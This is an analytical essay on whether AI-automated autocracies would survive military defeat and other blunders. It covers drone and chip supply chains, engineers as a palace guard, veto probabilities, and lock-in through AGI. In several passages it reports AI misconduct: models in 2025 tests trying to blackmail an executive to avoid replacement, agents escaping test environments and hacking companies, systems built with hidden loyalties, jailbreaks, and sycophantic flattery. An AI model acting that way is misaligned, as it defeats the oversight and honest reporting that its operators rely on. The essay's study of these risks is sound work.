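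**Batteries, magnets and motors.** Molloy found that drone makers depend almost totally on China for magnets, motors and some electronics, although some Ukrainian companies now get at least 80% of their components elsewhere. According to the International Energy Agency, China makes more than three-quarters of the world's batteries and about 94% of the strongest type of permanent magnet. Manufacturers elsewhere tend to hold small stocks, and after China restricted exports of some magnets in April 2025, several foreign car factories cut or stopped production within about two months. Almost every autocrat other than China's own rulers would be vulnerable to such restrictions.

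**Chips.** A drone can recognise targets with a module that fits in a hand and uses less power than an incandescent bulb. Searching a whole population's messages and video takes thousands of larger chips in data centres, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips. Once installed, the data-centre chips last for years. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that faulty chips or their memory caused 220 interruptions during 54 days of running 16,384 chips. Even if every interruption had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost only about 9% of them in a year at that rate.

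**Electricity.** Flying the drones takes little electricity. An FPV drone's battery holds roughly 0.2 kilowatt-hours, so charging 200,000 a month would take 40,000 kilowatt-hours. That averages about 55 kilowatts, as much as five or six servers with advanced AI chips draw. Data centres use far more. A typical one built for AI uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to the International Energy Agency. Data centres usually keep enough diesel to run their backup generators for a day or two.

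**Communications** cannot be stored. Enemy forces jam radio links and hunt for antennas and satellite terminals. In July 2025 Starlink, the satellite network owned by the American company SpaceX, failed for about two and a half hours, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces said it was down along the entire front. The Russian and Ukrainian armies also steer drones through fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. In January 2026 these drones typically had a range of 15 to 25 kilometres. The spool is heavy, and the cable can snag on trees.

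**Software and repair.** In 2023 most FPV drones used two radio bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, because each side kept learning to jam the other's signals. Developers of Ukraine's long-range drones make major changes to them every four to six weeks. If a force stopped updating its machines, many of them might become useless within months against an enemy that kept improving its jamming. Repair needs spare parts and people who know how to fit them.

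### Chip controls and the ways around them

The United States is already trying to deny China one of these supplies. It has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres abroad. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

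The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. Its existing models would keep working, so denying chips slows improvement long before it stops systems already running. Slower improvement would hurt a ruler in an arms race with another state, but it would do little to a surveillance system already good enough to watch his citizens.

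China also obtains chips despite the controls. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2 million AI chip components from TSMC, which had made them for companies that hid their link to Huawei. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. China makes its own chips too, but an American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions.

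Small chips are harder still to control. The Russian drone that Katola describes contained a module from Nvidia, an American company, more than four years into Western sanctions on Russia. A smuggler can carry modules for hundreds of drones in a suitcase, whereas a large data centre needs truckloads of chips and a building that satellites can see.

Even a complete embargo on parts may take decades to ground a force. Iran had 79 American F-14 fighters when the United States stopped supplying it after the 1979 revolution. Iranian engineers stripped some aircraft to repair others, copied parts and bought more on the black market, and a few of the fighters were still flying forty years later. But most no longer flew by then, and those that did would have fared badly against a modern air force.

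### How a failed war would strain every supply at once

A ruler can usually manage one shortage by drawing on his stocks or finding another supplier, but losing a war could cause every one of these shortages at once. The table gives rough estimates of how long an automated army could fight an equally strong enemy after each supply stopped.

| Supply | How long the army could fight without it | What a lost war might do to it |
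|---|---|---|
| New drones | Months | Battles use up the stock while bombing closes factories |
| Batteries and magnets | Months, because factories would soon stop | A blockade or the supplier's government stops imports |
| Data-centre chips | Years | One strike destroys thousands, and nobody will sell more |
| Electricity | Days on backup fuel for data centres; longer for drones with small generators | Enemy drones hit power stations and refineries |
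| Communications | Minutes to hours for remotely piloted machines | Jamming, or a foreign company that ends its service |
| Software updates | Weeks or months | The enemy studies captured machines |

The shortages make each other worse. Suppose a ruler has a million drones, builds 375,000 a month and uses 200,000, so his stock is growing. Then the war turns against him. His magnet supply falls by four-fifths, which cuts production to 75,000 a month, and heavier fighting doubles his use to 400,000. His stock now shrinks by 325,000 a month and runs out in about three months.

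Ukraine launched 110 long-range drones in January 2024 and 7,000 in March 2026, according to Molloy. Between January and May 2026 its drones hit at least 15 Russian oil refineries and put nearly 40% of the country's primary refining capacity out of action. More than 500 petrol stations in the Krasnodar region ran low on fuel. In June a drone strike hit a Moscow refinery that supplies about 40% of the city's fuel, despite more than 100 air defence systems around the capital. Russia's regime has survived these attacks so far, though it still has human soldiers and a friendly supplier in China.

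Enemy engineers could also study a captured drone with unencrypted code, like the one in Katola's account, to learn exactly how every drone of that model recognises a target. They could then design decoys or camouflage that fooled all of them. A prisoner is a more limited source, because he can reveal only what he knows and may lie. Encrypting the drones' code would make it harder to study, but a force that loses thousands of machines a month will give the enemy many chances to try.

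Human soldiers need much less to keep going. One of Molloy's interviewees argues that they "endure, adapt and persist under conditions that machines cannot". Some Ukrainian infantry stay in forward positions for 90 to 120 days, living on what drones and ground robots bring them. If a soldier needs about four kilograms of food and water a day, one 15-kilogram delivery lasts almost four days. A small drone flies for less than an hour on one charge. A soldier can also take food from a farm, repair a rifle with parts from another, or walk home if the trucks stop running.

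This ability to improvise does not always help the ruler. Syria's badly paid conscripts also knew how to improvise, and many left when the rebels attacked in 2024. Losing power disables a machine but does not turn it against the ruler, and the machine may work again when the power returns.

### Fighting an army and holding down a city

Most of these figures come from a war between two industrial states that destroy each other's machines every day, which unarmed citizens cannot do. Hong Kong's protesters used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, which made identification harder but left the police with nearly all their equipment.

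A domestic force could therefore be much smaller and easier to supply than an army. Suppose a ruler polices his cities with 50,000 machines and loses 2% of them a month to accidents, wear and sabotage. He would need 1,000 replacements a month, so a stockpile of 24,000 would last two years. Supplying the Ukrainian army at its 2025 rate for two years would take 4.8 million drones. The police machines would also need fewer software updates, since most protesters have no jammers or engineers to counter the machines. A blockade might therefore take years to weaken the ruler's police, even if it ruined his army within months.

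Drones can already terrorise civilians. A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that Russian drone crews had committed crimes against humanity by deliberately attacking civilians in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson. The attacks made it dangerous to walk or drive outside and led thousands to leave. The pilots were foreign soldiers across a river, so they had less reason to refuse than soldiers ordered to attack their own city.

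A government can use drones to drive people indoors more easily than to govern them. In March 2025, Haiti's government began using explosive drones against the gangs that held most of its capital. The drones killed hundreds of people that year, but the gangs kept most of their territory because the government had too few police to take it back. An unarmed crowd would be easier to disperse than those armed gangs, but the regime would still need workers to return to the factories the next morning, and a drone that can only watch or kill is poorly suited to making them work.

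The minimum number of people needed to hold down a country with today's machines is uncertain. Iranians protested in roughly 200 towns and cities in January. Ten drone crews of five people in each would require 10,000 operators, far fewer people than the Guards and the Basij have. Crews might need help to clear side streets, guard prisoners or work in heavy rain and fog, when many small drones cannot fly. If remote control let one crew cover several towns, fewer operators would be needed, unless the protests all peaked on the same night. They did in Iran, so the government would have needed most of its crews at once.

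## Engineers and operators as the people a ruler would still need

Ten thousand drone operators are few compared with an army, but a mutiny could still spread among them. A ruler whose machines needed less human control could do without most of these operators and would depend mainly on the engineers who kept the software working. In *The AI Autocrat*, an October 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Gunitsky and Schneier argue that such a ruler would exchange many unreliable subordinates for a few whose work he could not judge.

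### A palace guard of programmers

Replacing officials with software could end the trade-off between loyalty and competence, but people would still have to maintain and retrain the software. Gunitsky and Schneier call these people "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and eventually auctioned the throne.

An engineer's betrayal is harder for a ruler to detect than a general's tank movements, because a late alert could also be the result of a server failure. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary company, sent an armed column towards Moscow, and Putin relied on his security services for information. Gunitsky and Schneier expect future rulers to get such warnings from software that sorts intercepted messages and camera footage. Engineers who had made a deal with a challenger could delay the warnings by a few hours, or let a recognition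 system fail while the challenger's column was on the road.

Engineers and operators could also raise the threshold at which the software flags a suspect, which would cut false alarms but let more plotters escape. A ruler who saw only the number of false alarms would think the system had improved.

The main evidence that rulers already worry about losing engineers and operators comes from Russia. IT specialists began to leave the country after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The government responded by deferring their conscription, exempting their companies from taxes and subsidising their mortgages. When Putin ordered a mobilisation seven months later, it gave IT workers waivers. Gunitsky explains that a government cannot know in advance which engineers it will need or train new ones quickly, so it has to keep everyone who might be able to do the job.

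The waivers show that programmers are hard to replace. They are weaker evidence that programmers endanger a ruler, because Russian banks, phone companies and arms makers also need programmers, and the government was responding to emigration, not sabotage. Keeping a large pool of engineers also weakens each one's position, because the government can then replace him.

Local governments in China began to roll back the Zero Trust surveillance system under pressure from the officials it monitored, which shows that insiders can defeat such a system even when it works. But those officials ran local government, and there were too many of them for their superiors to punish them all without disrupting it. A handful of engineers would not have that protection and would have to rely on their technical skill.

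A ruler could also turn surveillance on the engineers, as *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* predicts for officials in general. Surveillance software might detect that an engineer was spending more than he earned. It would be less likely to catch one who acted alone and took no money, and the people who maintained it could alter their own records. The ruler could hire a second team to check the first, as Saddam Hussein set his security agencies to watch each other, but he would need twice as many people with scarce skills.

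No engineers are known to have brought down an autocrat by tampering with his software. The argument is based on what they would be able to do and on how earlier palace guards behaved.

### AI that belongs to somebody else

Even China relies on private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu to build its most advanced AI systems, and most other autocracies will have to rent theirs from abroad. The United Arab Emirates, which has ambitious plans to automate its government, is getting a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi that two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate. Gunitsky concludes that the digital praetorians of a Gulf monarchy would answer partly to Washington.

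Rulers have often preferred foreign guards, who have few ties to local plotters. Byzantine emperors recruited their Varangian Guard largely from Scandinavia and later England. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid a company belonging to Erik Prince, an American military contractor, half a billion dollars to build a foreign battalion for use against internal revolts. Foreign engineers would also have few local ties, but another government could order their employer to stop serving the ruler.

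The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly this can happen, although its order was not aimed at an autocrat. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American AI developer received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company disabled both models for all customers because, as Schneier explains, it could not tell Americans from foreigners.

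The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but an American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the order as a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring the models. Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* that both models were available again.

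The controls lasted eighteen days. The tsar fell within eight days of the first bread marches in Petrograd, and Syria's army dissolved in twelve, so a ruler who lost his surveillance software for eighteen days during a crisis might be out of office before it came back. But the order left Anthropic's other models running, and the company said that rival models could find the same software flaws that had apparently worried the government. A foreign customer could have switched suppliers. An order aimed at one ruler, however, would probably cover every American supplier, so he would have to look elsewhere, perhaps to China.

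A ruler could keep anyone abroad from switching off his AI model by running a downloaded one on his own computers, but he would then need his own engineers. Target-recognition software stored on his drones would also keep working after a foreign shut-off, so the shut-off would damage his surveillance more than his weapons.

A shut-off, like an invasion, is more likely after some blunders than others. A ruler who attacked an American ally could expect to lose access to American software, while one whose policies caused a famine might keep it.

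### Vetoes and spare operators

The danger from a small group of insiders depends on whether the ruler needs all of them or could manage with any one of them. Suppose he has an army of a thousand soldiers, each of whom has a 95% chance of obeying a given order, and he needs at least 800 to obey. On average 950 will, and the chance that fewer than 800 do is practically zero.

Now suppose machines replace the soldiers and five operators control the machines. Each operator also has a 95% chance of obeying. If the machines work only when all five obey, the order fails with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If any one of the five can run all the machines, the order fails only when all five refuse, which has a probability of 0.05⁵, or about one in three million.

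A blunder then cuts each person's probability of obeying to 60%.

| What the ruler needs | Chance of failure before the blunder | Chance of failure after it |
|---|---|---|
| 800 of 1,000 soldiers | Almost none | Almost certain |
| All five operators | 23% | 92% |
| Any one of five operators | About one in three million | 1% |

Automation makes a ruler less safe in ordinary times, and hardly any safer after a disaster, if each operator holds a veto. If the operators can stand in for each other, he can survive a blunder that would have lost him his army. A ruler with five operators could be in either position, so the number of insiders is of little use until we know how easily he could do without each one.

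Soldiers give the ruler less warning than the table suggests. When each soldier's probability of obeying falls from 95% to 85%, the army still almost never fails, but at 75% it almost always does. Five operators with vetoes would already have failed him now and then, which would have given him more reason to look for replacements before the disaster.

The calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but real soldiers and operators watch their colleagues, share the same news and sometimes plot together. If they all always made the same choice, the order would fail 5% of the time before the blunder and 40% after it, whether the ruler needed one operator, five operators or 800 soldiers. Acting together makes interchangeable operators much more dangerous to the ruler, raising the chance of failure after a blunder from 1% to 40%. It makes operators with vetoes less dangerous, because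 five separate chances of a refusal become one. A ruler with spare operators would have good reason to keep them in different buildings and stop them from talking to each other.

The calculation also covers only refusal. An operator who can run every machine alone can also use them against the ruler. Suppose that after the blunder each of the five has a 10% chance of trying this. If any one of them can do it alone, the chance that at least one tries is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If all five have to take part, the chance that they all try is one in 100,000. The ruler can protect himself against refusal by giving each operator full control, or against betrayal by requiring several to act together, but each protection weakens the other.

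### Command from a single point

Armed forces already face a version of this problem, and automation would make it worse. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes an army as a network in which each level turns broad orders into more specific ones for the level below. An order to take an island becomes orders to steer a ship or engage a target. The people at each level nearly always obey, but they can question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it if it is plainly illegal. A corrupt or mistaken order therefore does not automatically reach the whole force.

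Machines could remove these opportunities one level at a time. In one current design, the pilot of a crewed aircraft directs several drones in place of human wingmen. In the next step, a lead drone receives a general task, such as suppressing the air defences in one area, and assigns targets to the other drones. If militaries kept automating the next level up, only the person at the top would remain, and anyone who gained control of that position would control every weapon. Torges notes that the danger grows long before this point, because it is easier to compromise a handful of positions than a thousand. A foreign hacker or one of the few remaining insiders could compromise them, or an AI system could misuse its own place in the chain of command.

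Nuclear states have managed a similar concentration of force for decades, and Torges draws three kinds of safeguard from their experience. One is to authenticate orders cryptographically, so that weapons respond only to genuine ones. An autocrat would want this, but someone would have to manage the keys. He would also have reason to divide the force so that nobody in a single post could control all of it.

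Dividing the force gives the ruler only limited protection. Suppose each of the five operators controls a fifth of the machines and the ruler needs four-fifths of them, the same share as with the soldiers. His order then fails 2% of the time before the blunder, compared with 23% when any one of the five can block it, but it still fails 66% of the time afterwards. Divided forces also find it harder to fight together, as Saddam's army did.

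The remaining safeguard is a check on orders, either by requiring a second person's agreement or by building machines that refuse illegal commands. Torges expects commanders to resist it because it constrains them. An autocrat has even more reason to resist, since the second person could withhold agreement when a crowd surrounds the palace. He would probably accept the safeguards that keep other people from taking his machines but reject the one that might stop him from blundering.

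None of this helps if the machines were disloyal from the start. Davidson and colleagues warn that developers could build AI systems with secret loyalties. These systems would behave normally and pass security tests but serve somebody else when it mattered. They compare such a system to a human spy, except that a few compromised systems could give rise to an entire AI workforce. A thousand robots running copies of the same software would not act independently as a thousand soldiers could, so they might all obey the ruler for years and then all stop on the same day.

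Davidson and colleagues consider the leaders of AI projects the most likely source of hidden loyalties, especially leaders who have replaced their own staff with AI. They recommend conducting audits and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. An autocrat who followed this advice would have to show his most sensitive systems to outside experts, and he would be no better able to judge the auditors than to judge the engineers.

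### What a disaster would do to the engineers

Engineers would largely escape the hardships that turned soldiers against their rulers in the past. They do not die at the front, and because there are few of them, a ruler could keep paying and feeding them through a bankruptcy or a famine.

Blame is more likely to turn engineers and operators against the ruler. If a war began because the software misjudged the enemy, the ruler might punish the people who maintained the software, whether or not they were at fault. Goemans suggests that officers have mounted coups after defeats partly because they feared for their careers, and engineers could have the same motive.

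An example with invented numbers shows how much the fear of blame might matter. An engineer values his present life at 10. A rival offers him a position worth 40, but if the plot fails he will go to prison, which he values at −50. He gains by joining only if he thinks the plot has more than a two-thirds chance of success. Then a war goes wrong, and he expects the ruler to blame him, which cuts the value of staying loyal to −20. He now gains by joining if he thinks the chance of success is more than one-third.

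Engineers would judge a plot against the ruler by the kind of disaster he had caused, because they would know better than almost anyone whether his machines still worked. They would have little reason to expect his fall during a famine that left the machines intact, but they might start looking for a way out if an invasion was destroying thousands of drones a week.

A foreign government could offer the engineers a bribe. Paying five engineers $20 million each would cost $100 million, a tiny fraction of the price of an invasion. The engineers would have to believe the offer, and foreign agents would have to reach them without the ruler noticing. But if each engineer held a veto, only one of the five would have to accept.

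Many engineers would have safer options than plotting against the ruler. They could ask for more money or influence. Iran's Revolutionary Guards gained influence after they saved the regime in 2026. Such demands would leave the ruler in office, though perhaps taking orders from his technical staff. Engineers could also emigrate, as Russian programmers did, but that would weaken the ruler slowly, and he could close the border.

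### Who would rule after an engineers' revolt

Engineers who only stopped work would not end a regime unless somebody else took advantage of the stoppage. Rome's praetorians abandoned Nero in AD 68 in favour of Galba, a provincial governor who had rebelled. Nero killed himself and his family lost the throne, but emperors continued to rule Rome. In 193 the praetorians murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold his position to a rich senator, Didius Julianus. Julianus lasted about nine weeks, until Septimius Severus marched on Rome with legions from the Danube. The praetorians did not stop Severus, and he dismissed them.

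The praetorians could choose an emperor but could not protect him from a larger army. If a regime had automated all its forces, there might be no army outside the engineers' control, and a ruler the engineers chose could last much longer than Julianus did.

The regime's survival would depend on what the engineers did with the machines. If the engineers transferred control to a new leader picked by the ruling party, the ruler would fall but the regime would survive, as Egypt's did in 1981. If they gave control to a rival from outside the ruling group, or kept it themselves, the regime would end. Citizens might notice little difference, because the new rulers would have the same police robots and surveillance software.

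The engineers would return power to other people only if they disabled the machines and nobody could quickly repair them. A crowd could then hold the streets, and any remaining human soldiers would matter again. The light infantry who broke their rifles in Berlin in 1918 did something similar. Engineers have less reason to disable their machines than those soldiers had to break their rifles, because engineers' influence comes from a working system. Those who wanted to get rich or rule would keep the machines running, and only those who wanted to end dictatorship or keep the machines from an even worse rival would have reason to destroy them.

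### If AI can maintain itself

All of this assumes that the ruler still needs engineers. Gunitsky and Schneier expect that to remain true for the foreseeable future, but the AI researcher Gunitsky consulted does not. Davidson and colleagues describe how the leader of an AI company could replace employees with loyal AI and have it design the next generation of systems. A ruler who controlled such AI could dismiss his engineers one by one.

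If each engineer held a veto, the ruler would gain little from the first dismissals. After the blunder in the example, the chance that at least one engineer refuses is 92% with five engineers, 78% with three and 40% with one. It falls to zero only when no engineers are left. A regime that had automated nearly all of its maintenance could therefore still be fragile.

Engineers would lose their veto if AI could keep the system running long enough for the ruler to replace them. If it could do so for six months, for example, the ruler could hire or train somebody else in that time, and an engineer who walked out would cause a delay instead of a collapse. Maintaining the system for that long is much easier than running an army and its factories without people, so engineers could lose most of their leverage while the regime still employed many of them.

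The ruler would still be unable to judge the work himself, so he would have to rely on AI to check AI. If both systems came from the same developer, they might share the same hidden loyalty. Systems from different developers could inspect each other, but each developer could have built in a loyalty of its own. An engineer dismissed years earlier might still be able to switch off the ruler's automated police through a hidden loyalty left in the system.

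## Arguments and scenarios about a fully automated regime

If AI could do the engineers' work too, nobody inside the country could stop the ruler's machines by walking out. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher whom Collier interviewed in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, calls such AI self-sufficient. It would run its own mines, factories, chip plants and power stations, and would keep repairing itself and growing even if a plague killed every human. A ruler could manage with slightly less capable AI, because his machines would only have to replace their losses rather than grow.

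### The case that it could last indefinitely

In a 2008 chapter called "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether the worst dictatorships of the twentieth century were short-lived by nature or by luck. In a preview on Econlib (2005), he noted that Hitler's regime ended in military defeat, while the Soviet and Chinese regimes became milder after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thought later leaders lost faith partly because they could see how people lived in freer countries. A regime could shut out that knowledge, but it would then fall behind its rivals.

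Caplan therefore feared two developments most: technology that solves the problem of succession, and movement towards a world government, which would leave people no freer country to compare with their own. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists the technologies he had in mind, including better surveillance, ways to engineer people's behaviour and longer lives for leaders.

Only one of the endings in Caplan's account, Hitler's, followed from a blunder. He attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, and their armies helped to destroy him. A reliable way to choose successors would not have saved him, but he would have survived in a world without foreign armies. Stalin and Mao both stayed in power through famines they had caused.

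On Econlib in 2008, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He admitted that this was partly guesswork. *Stable totalitarianism*, a later overview from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a figure of less than 1%, based on a very rough calculation. The two figures measure different things, because the overview covers regimes that last for many millennia or forever. It also suggests that permanent rule over one large country may be more likely than permanent rule over the world.

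A regime with a 5% risk of a fatal disaster in each decade would have only a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance, it would have to cut the risk to about 0.7% a decade.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could push the risk far lower. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people can. Their argument has roughly four steps:

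1. The founders of an institution record its goals in digital form, in as much detail as they like.
2. The institution keeps many copies in different places, compares them regularly and repairs any that have changed.
3. AGI systems interpret the goals and enforce them. Other systems check them for drift and can restore an earlier version.
4. The institution is strong enough to defeat any outside opponent.

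They concluded that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* makes a similar argument about an AGI whose goal is to enforce a constitution.

The second step relies on ordinary error correction. Suppose the institution keeps nine copies of a file, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong at a particular digit. If the errors are independent, the chance that a majority of the copies are wrong at that digit is about 1 in 80 million. Adding more copies reduces the risk further.

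The first three steps would protect a regime against damaged files and an heir who changes its goals, but they would do little about a mistaken belief. If the AGI wrongly expected a neighbour not to fight back, nine perfect copies of it would all support the invasion. A more capable AGI might make fewer such mistakes, but only the fourth step would let the regime survive one, by removing any enemy who could take advantage. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that most of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution together, whereas an autocrat surrounded by rivals would start without that protection.

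### Doubts about the machines and about permanence

Steckler doubts that rogue AI could seize physical power. To do so, it would have to capture existing weapons, build its own or persuade armed forces to stand down. The United States has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and people guard and operate most of the equipment, which has no internet connection. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment. He writes that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

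Armies also change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the country's nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Steckler concedes that a superintelligence might overcome any one of these obstacles, but he thinks it is unlikely to overcome all of them.

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) similarly objects to treating the physical world as a chessboard on which the cleverer player always wins. Kaveh accepts that a group of robots could become more capable than the best humans, but points out that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time.

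A ruler already has an army and can order its replacement, so he would not have to seize one. He would still face the delays. If replacing his soldiers took twenty years, he would depend for much of that time on human soldiers who could see what he was planning. A disaster in the tenth year could still bring him down in any of the usual ways. Steckler and Kaveh therefore give good reasons to doubt that a fully automated regime will appear soon, but weaker reasons to think that one would collapse once built.

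Political scientists who study China have different doubts. Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, admits he had worried that the Chinese government had "invented its way out of the problem of revolution". He asked two specialists in Chinese censorship, Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, about this. Pan replied that no technology favours rulers or citizens by nature. Social media did not lead to democracy, although people called it a liberation technology during the Arab uprisings. Roberts said that governments keep finding new ways to watch people, and people keep finding ways around them. She also suggested that AI could do some of the work of the civil society groups that China has suppressed, such as searching millions of official documents for evidence to use in court against a local government.

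These replies are convincing about regimes that still depend on people. Evidence of corruption is useful if a judge, an official or a rival faction will act on it, and a fully automated regime might have none of these. Pan thinks surveillance provokes a backlash only when it harms a large share of the population, as China's pandemic lockdowns did in 2022. If machines did all the policing and production, even a backlash from the whole population might not threaten the ruler.

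### The machines as a sixth channel

A loyal bodyguard may ignore a foolish order because he wants the ruler to survive, but an obedient machine carries out the order even if it harms the ruler. Machines could therefore endanger a regime in ways that do not fit any of the five channels.

**Refusal.** Truex quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who warns that AI could free autocrats from the limits that human enforcers set. That depends on whether developers train the AI to refuse. Truex also describes a test in which the political scientist Andy Hall eventually coaxed AI models into helping with authoritarian tasks. A determined ruler could also retrain a model. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and Pan points out that users can alter these to remove political restrictions. A ruler could use the same methods to remove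 restrictions on killing protesters.

Soldiers often became less willing to obey after a defeat, but a machine that reliably refused unlawful orders would not. It would refuse to carry out a massacre whether the regime had won or lost, and it would still guard the palace after a defeat. A ruler's blunder would lead it to disobey only if the ruler then gave orders that it had been trained to refuse.

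AI systems sometimes pursue goals that their developers did not intend. In simulated office tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes tried to blackmail an executive who planned to replace them. By October 2026, AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked companies, which Steckler considers a serious concern, although neither these agents nor the tested models controlled an army.

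Steckler doubts that AI will overthrow governments, partly because he expects armed forces to keep people in control of their weapons. A fully automated regime would have given up that safeguard on purpose. If its AI had aims of its own, a lost war might be a good time to act, since the ruler would be weak and might give the AI more authority to save himself. The regime could then end without any person gaining power.

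In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The computers failed together because they had all installed the same file, not because anyone had attacked them.

Suppose a ruler has 10,000 police machines, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing on any given day. The table compares three arrangements, each averaging ten failures a day.

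| Cause of failures | A typical day | How often half or more of the force fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate faults in each machine | About ten machines fail | Practically never |
| A fault that all the machines share | No machine fails | One day in 1,000, when the whole force fails |
| Two suppliers, each with its own shared fault | No machine fails | About one day in 500; the whole force fails one day in a million |

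A ruler who could hold his capital with half his machines would be much safer with two suppliers than with one. If he needed nearly all of them, a second supplier would double the number of days on which he was in danger.

In normal times, technicians or repair software might fix a fault shared by the machines before anyone could exploit it. But software is more likely to fail in conditions its developers did not test, and a disaster would create many such conditions at once. Crowds might behave in unfamiliar ways, sensors might be missing, and the ruler might give orders he had never given before. The machines could therefore be most likely to fail together when the ruler most needed them.

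### Whether automation would prevent blunders

If AI helped a ruler avoid disasters, he might have fewer to survive. Mao, for example, could have used satellite images and software to check his officials' inflated harvest reports independently. Roberts explains that AI could make a ruler less dependent on people whose incentives differ from his own, at least for collecting information.

A ruler could get better advice about staying in power without getting better advice about the economy. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, Caplan argues that communist regimes gave people poor incentives to make consumer goods but good incentives in the sectors leaders cared about, such as the army and the secret police. An automated regime with the same priorities might have excellent police software and still cause a famine.

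The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI could make an autocrat's decisions worse by reinforcing what he already believes. A biased system can produce results that strengthen its bias. If software sends police to districts with many past arrests, the police make more arrests there, and the new figures seem to confirm that the software was right. Meanwhile, a district full of quiet opponents looks loyal because nobody has investigated it. Farrell and his co-authors point out that people in a democracy can protest when a system treats them unfairly, which gives its owners a reason to correct it. In an autocracy, the people at the top may never learn of the bias.

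Eddie Yang, another political scientist, tested part of this argument. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) describes how Yang ran 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, through a model that a Chinese social media company had used to detect politically sensitive content. Yang found that machine learning does not let a government silence people and still learn what they think. People who fear punishment do not write their real opinions, so the model has few examples to learn from. According to Roberts, the gap is most harmful in a crisis, when people suddenly say things that the model has never seen. Yang also found that data from freer countries can improve such models, but a world government would no longer have that data.

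Censorship may do less damage to other kinds of software. Pan says Chinese models perform very well at most tasks, because most tasks have nothing to do with politics. But politics can come up unexpectedly, as when Pan asked the Chinese model DeepSeek about visiting the Great Wall and it erased the whole conversation, including the ticket prices, once Mao Zedong's name appeared. A ruler could avoid that problem by keeping an uncensored model for himself, but it would still have no information about opinions people had never expressed.

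A ruler might also spoil the advice himself. Gunitsky and Schneier are right that software need not have ambitions, but it can still flatter him. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, partly as a result of training that relied too much on their immediate approval. An autocrat who rewarded agreeable answers and had developers retrain any system that contradicted him could end up with software that avoids telling him he is wrong, just as his ministers do.

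Automation would also make it easier to carry out a bad plan. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) judges that strategic air power failed in the war on Iran even with help from AI. Better targeting could not have corrected a mistaken belief that bombing would bring down the regime.

Replacing officials with machines would make disasters rarer only if AI gave the ruler information that prevented a larger share of his bad orders than disobedient officials now stall or soften. Nobody has measured either share. Suppose a ruler gives ten disastrous orders in twenty years and his officials stall or soften six, so that four do their full damage. If better information led him to give only five, but machines carried out all five, the country would suffer one more disaster than before.

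### A lost war under three conditions

The result of a blunder would also depend on the regime's enemies. Suppose a fully automated regime has 100,000 armed machines, needs 20,000 of them to control its own population, and loses 50,000 in a failed war. These numbers are invented, and all the outcomes, including those in the table, are inferences.

| Channel | A stronger rival willing to invade | Rivals held off by nuclear weapons | No rival |
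|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' defection | Closed, because there are no officers | Closed | Closed |
| Elite abandonment | Closed, unless someone else can command the machines | The same | The same |
| Mass revolt | Cannot win alone, but helps the invader | Fails while 20,000 machines work | Fails while 20,000 machines work |
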